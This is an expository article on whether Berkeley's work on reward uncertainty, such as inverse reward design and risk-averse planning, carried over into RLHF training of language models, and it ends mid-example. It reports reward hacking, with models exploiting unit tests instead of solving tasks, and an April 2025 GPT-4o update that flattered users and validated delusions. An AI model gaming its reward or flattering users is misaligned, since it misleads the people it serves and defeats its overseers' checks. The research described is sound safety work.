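# Whether Berkeley's ideas about reward uncertainty reached language model training

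## Proxy rewards, reward models and the three ideas

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed an approach to AI safety based on uncertainty about the objective. A machine trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, and the people who specify that reward often get it slightly wrong. The Berkeley researchers proposed that the machine should treat its reward as uncertain evidence of what people want, act cautiously where that evidence is limited, and learn from many kinds of human feedback at once. They tested these proposals mostly in gridworlds (simulated worlds made of a few squares) and on robots. Large language models are now the best-known systems trained on human feedback, and the question is whether the Berkeley ideas reached them.

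Berkeley's ideas about reward uncertainty partly reached language model training, often by other routes. Developers learn a reward from human judgements, but the standard method then maximizes a single learned reward as if it were right. Developers and researchers have reintroduced caution through two penalties. The first, for straying from the model's earlier behaviour, is common practice. The second, based on disagreement between several learned rewards, is better known from research papers. Many kinds of feedback shape today's models, but largely in separate stages of training rather than through a single inference about what people want.

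Much of the original work came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It started in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). In *Our Research*, CHAI objects to building AI on "maximizing some proxy for value" and aims to rebuild the field on "provably beneficial principles".

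### The true reward and its proxy

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes the way the designer or user wants. Nobody observes it directly, so training uses a proxy reward that somebody wrote down or a model learned from data.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update on 28 April because the model was validating nearly anything users told it, including one user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. According to OpenAI, whose account Lambert follows in *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models, the company had added a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the other rewards during training. A thumbs-up is decent evidence that an answer helped the user, but it is also evidence that the answer flattered them, and the proxy reward did not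 separate the two. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in comparison trials preferred the new model, so these proxies missed the fault too, although expert testers had said that the model "felt off".

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on human preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model.

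The instruction-following model from the first step is the reference policy. A policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. For a prompt $x$ the reference policy produces two answers, and a person picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

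$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and anyone comparing scores from two reward models has to put them on a common scale first.

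The reward model $r_\phi$ is a neural network, usually itself a language model with an output layer that produces a single number. Its training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Afterwards the network can score answers that no person has ever judged. Those scores are extrapolations.

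In the last step the policy $\pi$ learns to produce answers that score well, subject to a deduction for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) has the objective in its usual form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

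The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained policy gives. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, that answer contributes $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the deduction is 0.23 points of reward. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ and rescales, so an answer that the reference policy would never give stays impossible. Lambert considers this KL penalty the main safeguard against a faulty proxy in practice. But nothing in the formula represents doubt about $r_\phi$, and $\beta$ is the same whether a prompt resembles thousands of the comparisons or none of them.

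Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model without further training. It draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

RLHF is now one of several methods used in this kind of training. Lambert lists it beside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a check such as a unit test. Verifiable rewards are also proxies, and models trained on them have exploited the tests instead of solving the task. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that scores well by exploiting a proxy's errors.

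### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Measuring it is expensive because finding the true reward means repeatedly asking people for judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and kept a tenth of the labels for testing. On the rest they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and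 the gold model.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score, with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at the start, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward under best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimized further before the true reward fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

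Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward comes from selection on noise, because the top scorer among many answers tends to be one whose error raised its score. Gao and colleagues show that independent, well-behaved noise can only slow the rise in true reward. If the true reward has variance $V_X$ and the noise $V_Z$, each extra point of proxy reward still brings $V_X/(V_X+V_Z)$ points of true reward on average, and that fraction is positive. They therefore attribute the curve's downturn mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The Berkeley researchers wanted a machine to be careful in just this situation.

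In these runs the KL penalty amounted to early stopping, because it halted the policy sooner on the same curve without leading to a better one. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The experiment also leaves out the part of the problem that made the GPT-4o update fail, since a gold reward model cannot reproduce the gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

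All this is history by the standards of the field, but the basic shape has held up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with openly available models. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the quantity of preference data matters, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed one. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Their theory caps the gain over the reference policy at about

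$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend, $\sigma$ here is the spread of true rewards among answers, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. So the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the data, and a policy that moves further than its comparisons support risks overoptimization. The returns to data are also meagre: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The evidence has its limits. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, and Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled answers without training any policy.

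### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether more feedback would correct a reward model's errors depends on the source of its uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Gao and colleagues encountered it when they trained reward models on small datasets. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the preferred answer, and they all improved beyond that point.

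Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves. Coste and colleagues note that human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons. If 70% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, another hundred thousand labels would pin down that figure, and the corresponding Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.85 points, very precisely, but the next annotator would still have a 30% chance of picking the second answer. A reward model's prediction does not by itself separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The model may predict 50% for a pair because people split evenly over it, or because it has learned nothing about answers of that sort.

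### Three ideas, three tests

The first Berkeley idea is that a written reward, the proxy, is evidence of what its author intended in the situations they had in mind, and the machine should infer the true reward from it, as in CHAI's inverse reward design. The second idea, caution, is that when several candidate true rewards remain plausible, the machine should avoid behaviour that would score very badly under some of them. The third, combination, is that comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and other human choices are all evidence about the same true reward, so a single statistical model can use them all, as in reward-rational choice.

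Saying that one of these ideas "reappeared" in language model training could mean that something there does the same job, that it uses the same mathematics, or that documented citations or people link it to the original idea. An idea that meets all three criteria carried over. If something does the same job but has no traceable link to the idea, it was probably invented separately. If nothing does the job, the idea has no counterpart in language model training, however often people cite it. Shared mathematics alone is weak evidence of influence, because much of the mathematics is older than CHAI.

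The tests give different results for the KL penalty. The penalty provides some of the caution by keeping the policy near the kind of answers the reward model saw in training. But its mathematics uses one reward function and assigns no probabilities to alternatives. Gao and colleagues credit Tomasz Korbak and colleagues with a Bayesian reading of the penalty, in which the reference policy serves as the prior belief. That inference is about which answers to give, though, and the reward stays fixed.

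Ensembles, sets of reward models trained for the same job, come closer. Coste and colleagues lower an answer's reward where the members disagree, or take the lowest score that any member gives. Both methods match the idea of caution in purpose and form. However, they trace ensembles to "wider machine learning" and the worst-case rule to a 2004 optimization textbook. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) does list one of the four researchers, David Krueger, among CHAI's affiliates, but this proves contact and not much more.

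The same report contains a firmer link. Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao wrote a 2022 paper with Russell on pessimism in reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. A year later, with Michael Jordan, they applied pessimism to learning from human comparisons. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, a policy trained directly on the fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers. This work connects two of Russell's collaborators to a task used in language model training, but the result is a theorem about linear rewards and is little evidence of what developers do.

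Citations can make the link between Berkeley's ideas and language model training look stronger or weaker than it is. Gao and colleagues cite work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the latter a co-author of Russell's, for overoptimization curves very like their own. Both study the same problem, but Gao and colleagues' experiment contains no reward uncertainty. Fitting a reward model is also closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, on which Russell co-wrote an early paper in 2000. Yet in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) find little mention of inverse reinforcement learning in the RLHF literature. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path by which a stable form of RLHF emerged.

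## Inverse reward design: a written reward as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the reasoning of inverse reinforcement learning to a written reward function. Such a reward is good evidence of what its designer wants in the situations she checked, but much weaker evidence of what she wants elsewhere. All five researchers, including Russell, were at Berkeley, and Pieter Abbeel also listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

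In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and when Rob meets lava, maximizing her reward means driving straight in. She can't prevent this by listing every hazard in advance, because some hazards won't have occurred to anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead tell the robot which environment Alice designed the reward for. That environment had no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there as the reward she wrote. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that she wouldn't mind Rob driving into lava.

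People interpret each other's words in a similar way. If somebody says that some of the apples are red, listeners conclude that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow this account from the study of language. The implications of a written reward depend on what else the designer could have written and what difference it would have made. For example, a lava penalty would have made no difference where there was no lava, so its absence doesn't imply that the designer was indifferent to lava.

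### From the proxy to a posterior

The method rests on one assumption about designers: they are likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with linear rewards. A route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells, and its reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. The true weights are $w^*$, the proxy weights are $\tilde w$, and $\tilde M$ is the training world, meaning the map and its rules without any reward. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is then

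$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The robot plans with the proxy, and the true reward measures how good the result is. The constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient of the same name) represents how good the designer is at writing proxies that work well in training. If $\beta=0$, she writes proxies at random, so they carry no information about the true reward. When $\beta$ is large, she rarely writes one that leads to bad results in training.

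Let $\phi_v$ stand for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it plans with weights $v$ in the training world. Bayes' rule turns the designer's probabilities around and gives a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{\tilde w})}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_{v})\,dv$$

The denominator $\tilde Z(w)$ can account for most of what Rob infers from the written reward. Suppose a training map has a four-step route that crosses two grass cells and a six-step route that stays on dirt. Each step subtracts one point. Alice can give grass a weight of 0, −2 or −5, and she writes −2. The grass route then scores −8 and the dirt route −6, so Rob stays on the dirt. He would have done the same if she had written −5, but would have crossed the grass if she had written 0.

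The dirt route is worth −6 whatever Alice thinks of grass, so the numerator is the same for all three candidates. They differ in how well she could have done with another proxy. If she doesn't mind grass, writing 0 would have earned her −4, so writing −2 was a mistake. With $\beta=1$ and equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability is 9.9% for a true grass weight of 0, 43.6% for −2 and 46.5% for −5. With $\beta=3$, the probability of 0 drops to about 0.2%. The method does not favour the number Alice wrote over another that leads to the same behaviour.

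Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior.

### Computing the denominator

Alice had three proxies to choose from in this example. Real weights vary continuously, so $\tilde Z(w)$ integrates over every proxy she might have written. Evaluating each proxy also requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do with it. Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable.

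Bayes' rule contains another constant, the overall probability of the observed proxy. Unlike $\tilde Z(w)$, this constant is the same for every candidate $w$, so it cancels when a program compares two candidates. The two are easy to confuse. One referee of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) mistook the integral over proxies for the constant that cancels, and revised the score after a clarification, according to the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS published with the paper.

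Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One draws a finite sample of weights $w_0,\dots,w_{N-1}$, plans with each of them in the training world, and replaces the integral with a sum. In *Inverse Reward Design* the estimate is

$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ are the features that result from planning with $w_i$. The extra term at the front is the behaviour that would be best under $w$ itself. The researchers added it because it helped in practice. A likely reason is that a small sample may contain no behaviour that suits $w$, and the observed proxy would then look like a better choice under $w$ than it was.

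The other approximation compares the robot's behaviour with all possible routes, where the exact version compares it with the results of all possible proxies:

$$Z(w)=\Big(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot uses the proxy to plan a route through the training map, treats that route as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers her reward. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it assumes. On this reading, a written reward and a demonstration are the same kind of evidence, which is one source of the later Berkeley proposal to pool many kinds of feedback.

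### What a planner does with the posterior

Suppose the posterior makes lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, a report on the 2017 conference, describes the same situation as a tie between lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards. Rob can reach the target in four steps by crossing one lava cell, or in six by going around.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst |
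|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A planner that takes the proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0 and crosses it, because −4 beats −6. A planner that maximizes expected reward over the posterior also crosses it, for the same −4. All the work of inferring a posterior has changed nothing. The reason is that the reward is linear in the weights:

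$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top\phi(\xi)\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[w]\big)^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Maximizing expected reward is therefore the same as planning with the average weights as if they were certain. The plan would be the same even if the lava weights were −1,000, 0 and +1,000. Worst-case optimization scores each route by the lowest reward any candidate gives it, so it chooses the detour, which scores −6, over the route that scores −14.

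An expected-reward planner would also take the detour if the average lava weight were below −2, but that would have to come from the prior because the training map can't show this. The worst-case planner depends on the prior too, since it avoids lava only if at least one candidate penalizes lava. The prior matters more than its place in the formula suggests, because the robot has nothing else to go on for anything absent from training. One of the NIPS referees complained that the submitted draft did not discuss it.

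If the lava were replaced with a pot of gold, the numbers would stay the same, because the training map had no gold either. The worst-case planner would still go around it. If the gold is worth +10, Rob would score 12 points less than if he had collected it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback with the same example, and expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued that idea.

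### One worst case or many

A robot that plans for the worst case still has to decide how often the worst case may change. It can look for a single candidate reward that is worst for the whole route, or pick the worst candidate afresh at every step:

$$\text{whole route: } \max_\xi \min_{w} \, w^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\qquad \text{per step: } \max_\xi \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_{w}\, w^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Here $w$ ranges over a set of weights sampled from the posterior. The per-step version is more conservative because it can take the worst case at each step from a different $w$, even when those weights contradict each other.

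That turned out to be useful. Suppose the map has two unfamiliar terrains, lava and ice, and the program has drawn two samples. One has lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other has them reversed. A four-step route that crosses one cell of each scores −4 under both samples, because the terrain scores cancel and leave only −1 per step. The whole-route rule therefore ranks it above a six-step detour, which scores −6. The per-step rule subtracts 10 for the lava and 10 for the ice, which gives the shorter route −24, so the program takes the detour. A sample in which both terrains are bad would have corrected the whole-route rule, but a small set may not include one.

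Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-step rule substantially more robust than the whole-route rule, and this was their explanation. The per-step rule is also easier to compute, because each cell gets its own pessimistic reward and ordinary planning can then find the route. A whole-route minimum can't be calculated separately for each cell, so it needs a different kind of optimization.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

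Adding the same constant to every route's features doesn't change the choice of a planner that maximizes expected reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it also leaves the posterior unchanged. But it can affect a worst-case planner, and in the lava example it can reverse the planner's choice.

Which route has the better worst case depends on which one is used as the zero point. If both routes are scored relative to the detour, the detour scores 0. The lava route scores 2 points for the steps it saves plus whatever lava is worth, which comes to −8 at worst, so the detour wins. If both are scored relative to the lava route instead, the detour loses 2 points for its extra steps and also forgoes whatever lava is worth. It scores −12 at worst, when lava is worth +10, so the lava route wins. The map and the posterior are the same in both cases. The route used as the zero point looks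 safe because no candidate reward can assign it a loss.

A cautious planner therefore needs a zero point that someone has chosen for a reason. Formally, it maximizes $\min_w\,[\,w^\top\phi(\xi)-c_w\,]$, where $c_w$ is the reward of some reference behaviour under the same weights $w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- The robot's starting state. When the candidates disagree strongly, the robot tends to stay where it is.
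- The average features of the robot's behaviour in training. When in doubt, the robot tries to behave as it did there.
- All the routes available on the new map, through the logarithm of $\int\exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$. The robot looks for a route that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate.

Using the robot's training behaviour as the default worked best. The researchers thought this was because their training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it already knew. They expected the best default to vary from case to case. The KL penalty in RLHF also makes known behaviour the default.

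### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which a robot entered a lava cell. One robot took the proxy literally, and the others combined risk-averse planning with one of the two approximations of the posterior.

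In the simplest of the task's four versions, the robot could recognize lava, but the proxy had been chosen without any lava on the map. The second version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors each reported the terrain and always agreed in training, but at test time one reported lava as the target and the other reported it as grass. A robot that takes the proxy literally may head for these lava cells if they are close. The posterior gives about equal probability to rewards that rely on one sensor or the other, so the cautious robot goes to a target on which both agree. Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that ended up in lava in both versions, although the faults in the reward were rather different.

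In the other two versions, the robot could not recognize lava. Each terrain produced noisy readings of 50 numbers, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. She valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In the "raw observations" version, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled readings from these three terrains. The value this reward gave lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because many other weightings of the 50 numbers fit the familiar terrains equally well, and some of them penalize lava heavily.

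In the "classifier features" version, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. Every method did worse here. A map contains several lava cells, and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as the target. The posterior was also worse, because the method had to use a reward linear in the raw readings to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. This version is the closest of the four to a modern reward model, which also passes its input through a learned nonlinear network to produce a score.

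Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present these effects in bar charts without values, so the exact sizes are hard to state. The charts' scale stops at 40% of runs for the two simpler versions and at 80% for the two harder ones. The comparison also slightly favors the method in the simpler versions, because the researchers chose their planner based on its performance on those two tasks.

The researchers drew the proxy rewards at random in the simpler versions and set them by hand in the others, rather than collecting them from people. The first NIPS referee, who recommended acceptance, called the tasks toy problems and wanted to see the method applied to a realistic problem with a reward supplied by a person.

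Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. It has to solve planning problems explicitly during inference, which is slow. It assumes linear rewards, and it can only find a true reward that the prior allows for. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear combination of the three would express what Alice wants, and the posterior would spread its probability over wrong rewards. The method also treats a designer's errors as independent. A designer who made the same kind of mistake every time would lead it to the wrong reward, because each repetition would count as confirmation. Human raters who give feedback on language models often make consistent errors of this kind, such as preferring the longer or more flattering answer.

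### Milder forms of caution

Planning for the worst case lets a single far-fetched candidate determine the plan. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) replaces this rule with an adjustable mixture of the expected reward and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of the candidates. Its evidence is a set of demonstrations rather than a written proxy, but the planning problem is the same. With the lava numbers above and the worst third as the chosen fraction, the route through the lava scores $-4\lambda-14(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on expected reward, and the detour scores −6 for any $\lambda$. The robot therefore crosses the lava only if the designer sets $\lambda$ above 0.8.

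Another version of the method uses the demonstrator as a reference point, and the robot minimizes its regret relative to the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) applies this approach to the gradient-based training that RLHF also uses, and describes the resulting behaviour. Where the candidate rewards disagree about a state, the robot hedges by copying the demonstrator, a useful fallback that it would lack if its reference point were standing still. Where they agree, it visits good states more often than the demonstrator did and bad states less often, so it can outperform the demonstrator.

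Another option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared this rule with planning for the worst case on 12-by-12 gridworlds, applying both to per-step rewards. The worst-case rule used the lowest reward among 10 or 100 sampled candidates, and the variance penalty used a coefficient of 1 or 100. The coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of low regret (the true reward lost compared with a planner given the true reward) and low variance. When new terrain features kept appearing and the robot was still very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had almost half the variance of an expected-reward planner's routes.

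Caution hurt the robot's performance badly at first. In the examples Liampas shows, with a worst case over 100 samples or a variance coefficient of 100, the robot stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal, a failure he calls "blindness to success". The loss shrank abruptly once the robot had nearly identified the true reward, at about the point where an incautious planner also became optimal.

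Liampas also points out that a large enough variance penalty makes a harmful action with a certain reward look better than a useful action with an uncertain one, because a certain reward has no variance. A worst-case rule avoids this particular fault because it still counts a guaranteed loss as a loss. His evidence comes from one person's gridworld experiments with simulated answers, but the arithmetic holds generally, including for the ensembles of language reward models on which Coste and colleagues tested both rules.

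### People writing rewards

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, supplied the human designers that Lavaland lacked. They started from a familiar frustration. An engineer adjusts the reward until the robot behaves well in one environment, finds that the change has broken another, and goes back and forth. If a proxy is only evidence about the environment it was written for, she doesn't need one reward that works everywhere. She can write a separate reward for each environment and leave the combining to Bayes' rule:

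$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, and each factor is the designer model from inverse reward design applied to one environment. Multiplying the factors assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward.

In Ratner and colleagues' first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five gridworld maps, once map by map and once for all five together. The researchers chose the true reward themselves, showed participants the route it produced, and asked for a reward that would reproduce that route. They measured regret on 100 new maps. In the second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, designing a reward for each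 environment separately took 51.4% less time on average than designing one for all of them together, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

Part of that gain might come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied inverse reward design to the single reward that participants had written for all the environments together. This reduced the reward's regret in the gridworld study, which is direct evidence that treating a human-written reward as an observation works better than taking it literally. The separately designed rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

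Three follow-up experiments, each with 80 people, tested when splitting helps. On average, it still reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. Maps with only two types involved trivial trade-offs, and maps with all five were each as hard as the whole problem. Time savings were significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

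The follow-ups also found that when many different rewards produce the right route on a map, the map is easy to design for, but a correct proxy reveals little about the true reward. Maps on which few rewards worked were harder for participants but led to lower regret later.

These studies support treating a proxy as evidence but have little bearing on caution. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the posterior, which discards the uncertainty, as in the lava example. They mention risk-averse planning as an alternative but did not test it. They also gave participants the desired behaviour, whereas in practice a large part of the designer's job is working out what the robot should do.

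### Finding the maps where a reward fails

Reward design rarely ends with the first set of environments. A car's designers meet an odd traffic situation, see it handled badly, revise the reward and continue testing. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built this cycle into the inference. Their system keeps a posterior over the true reward, searches a large collection of possible environments, and proposes the one for which a new proxy from the designer should reduce its uncertainty most:

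$$f(M)=\mathbb{H}\big[w \mid \text{proxies so far}\big]-\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{H}\big[w \mid \text{proxies so far and a new one for } M\big]$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the posterior is spread. A new proxy for an environment teaches the system something only if plausible rewards lead to different driving there. The current reward fails in many of these environments.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The car's reward had six weighted features. With simulated designers and six different starting environments, the system's estimate of the reward had lower regret than the designer's latest proxy. It also beat versions of the procedure that proposed random environments or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Crowded roads were less informative than one might expect, and in one case the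 car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

They then worked with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the true reward this time, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, among them collisions, stopping and leaving the road. Rewards designed using the environments the system proposed led to the fewest violations on average in new environments, though the size of the difference appears only in a plot. Some of the proposed environments exposed faults that the rules missed, such as a car narrowly avoiding a collision, and the experts rated these among the clearest failures. Like a fixed reward, a fixed list of tests is limited to what its author thought of.

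Ratner and colleagues, like He and Dragan, ran all their experiments in simulation, with a handful of features whose meaning the designers knew. The approach also requires a good simulator or a learned model of the environments. Planning takes the most computation, because in every round the system must work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward in each candidate environment. He and Dragan could do this quickly only because their car followed simple equations that a computer can solve in large batches. They consider the direct approach intractable when behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, and leave a more efficient one as an open question. For a language model, every candidate reward would need its own training run, or at least its own round of best-of-n sampling.

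## Inferring the intended reward in language model training

Inverse reward design starts from the proxy reward that developers chose and infers which true rewards would have led them to choose it. No published method appears to apply it to a language model. Researchers have instead inferred rewards from models' answers and from what people say. Since 2025 they have also tried rewriting training prompts so that a model learns less of the flaw in its training signal.

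### Translating the method

*Inverse Reward Design* needs a prior and four other inputs: a training world, the proxy the designer wrote, the set of proxies she could have written, and a rule for how the machine behaves under each proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that the method assumes the last three are known. All four have counterparts in language model training, though the correspondence below is an interpretation, not an established result.

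| Inverse reward design | Language model training |
|---|---|
| Training map | The prompts and answers on which developers tested the reward |
| Written weights | A rubric, a unit test or a reward model |
| Other weights the designer could have written | Other rubrics, tests or reward models |
| Planner | A full reinforcement learning run, or best-of-n sampling |
| Features of a route | Properties of an answer, such as correctness and length |
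| New map with lava | Prompts or answers unlike those in the tests |

The translation works best for unit tests and rubrics (written criteria for scoring answers), because a person writes them with certain cases in mind. A programmer who checks a sorting function on three lists wants it to sort every list. But a program that has memorized the three results also passes, so one can't tell from the test alone whether the programmer wanted sorting or only those three outputs.

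Developers do not write a reward model's weights by hand, so the evidence of their intent is their decision to use the reward model in training after testing it. The comparisons used to train the reward model are more direct evidence of the true reward, and a Bayesian method could start from them without modelling the developers.

### Two readings of a reward for length

Suppose a developer collects comparisons in which the better answer is always the longer one. For simplicity, assume each answer's quality score equals its length in hundreds of words. Her reward model learns to score length alone. She tests it by having it pick the best of several answers from the same collection, and its picks are good.

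At least two true rewards fit this history. She may care only about quality, or she may weight quality and length equally because her users like thorough answers. Each answer in the collection gets the same score under both rewards, so the reward model did equally well under either, as would any other proxy she could have tested this way. The numerator and denominator of the posterior are therefore the same for both, and their relative probability is unchanged from the prior, so the fact that the reward model scores only length is no evidence that she wants length.

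Now a user asks a simple question, and the model can give a 100-word answer of quality 2 or a padded 500-word answer of quality 1.

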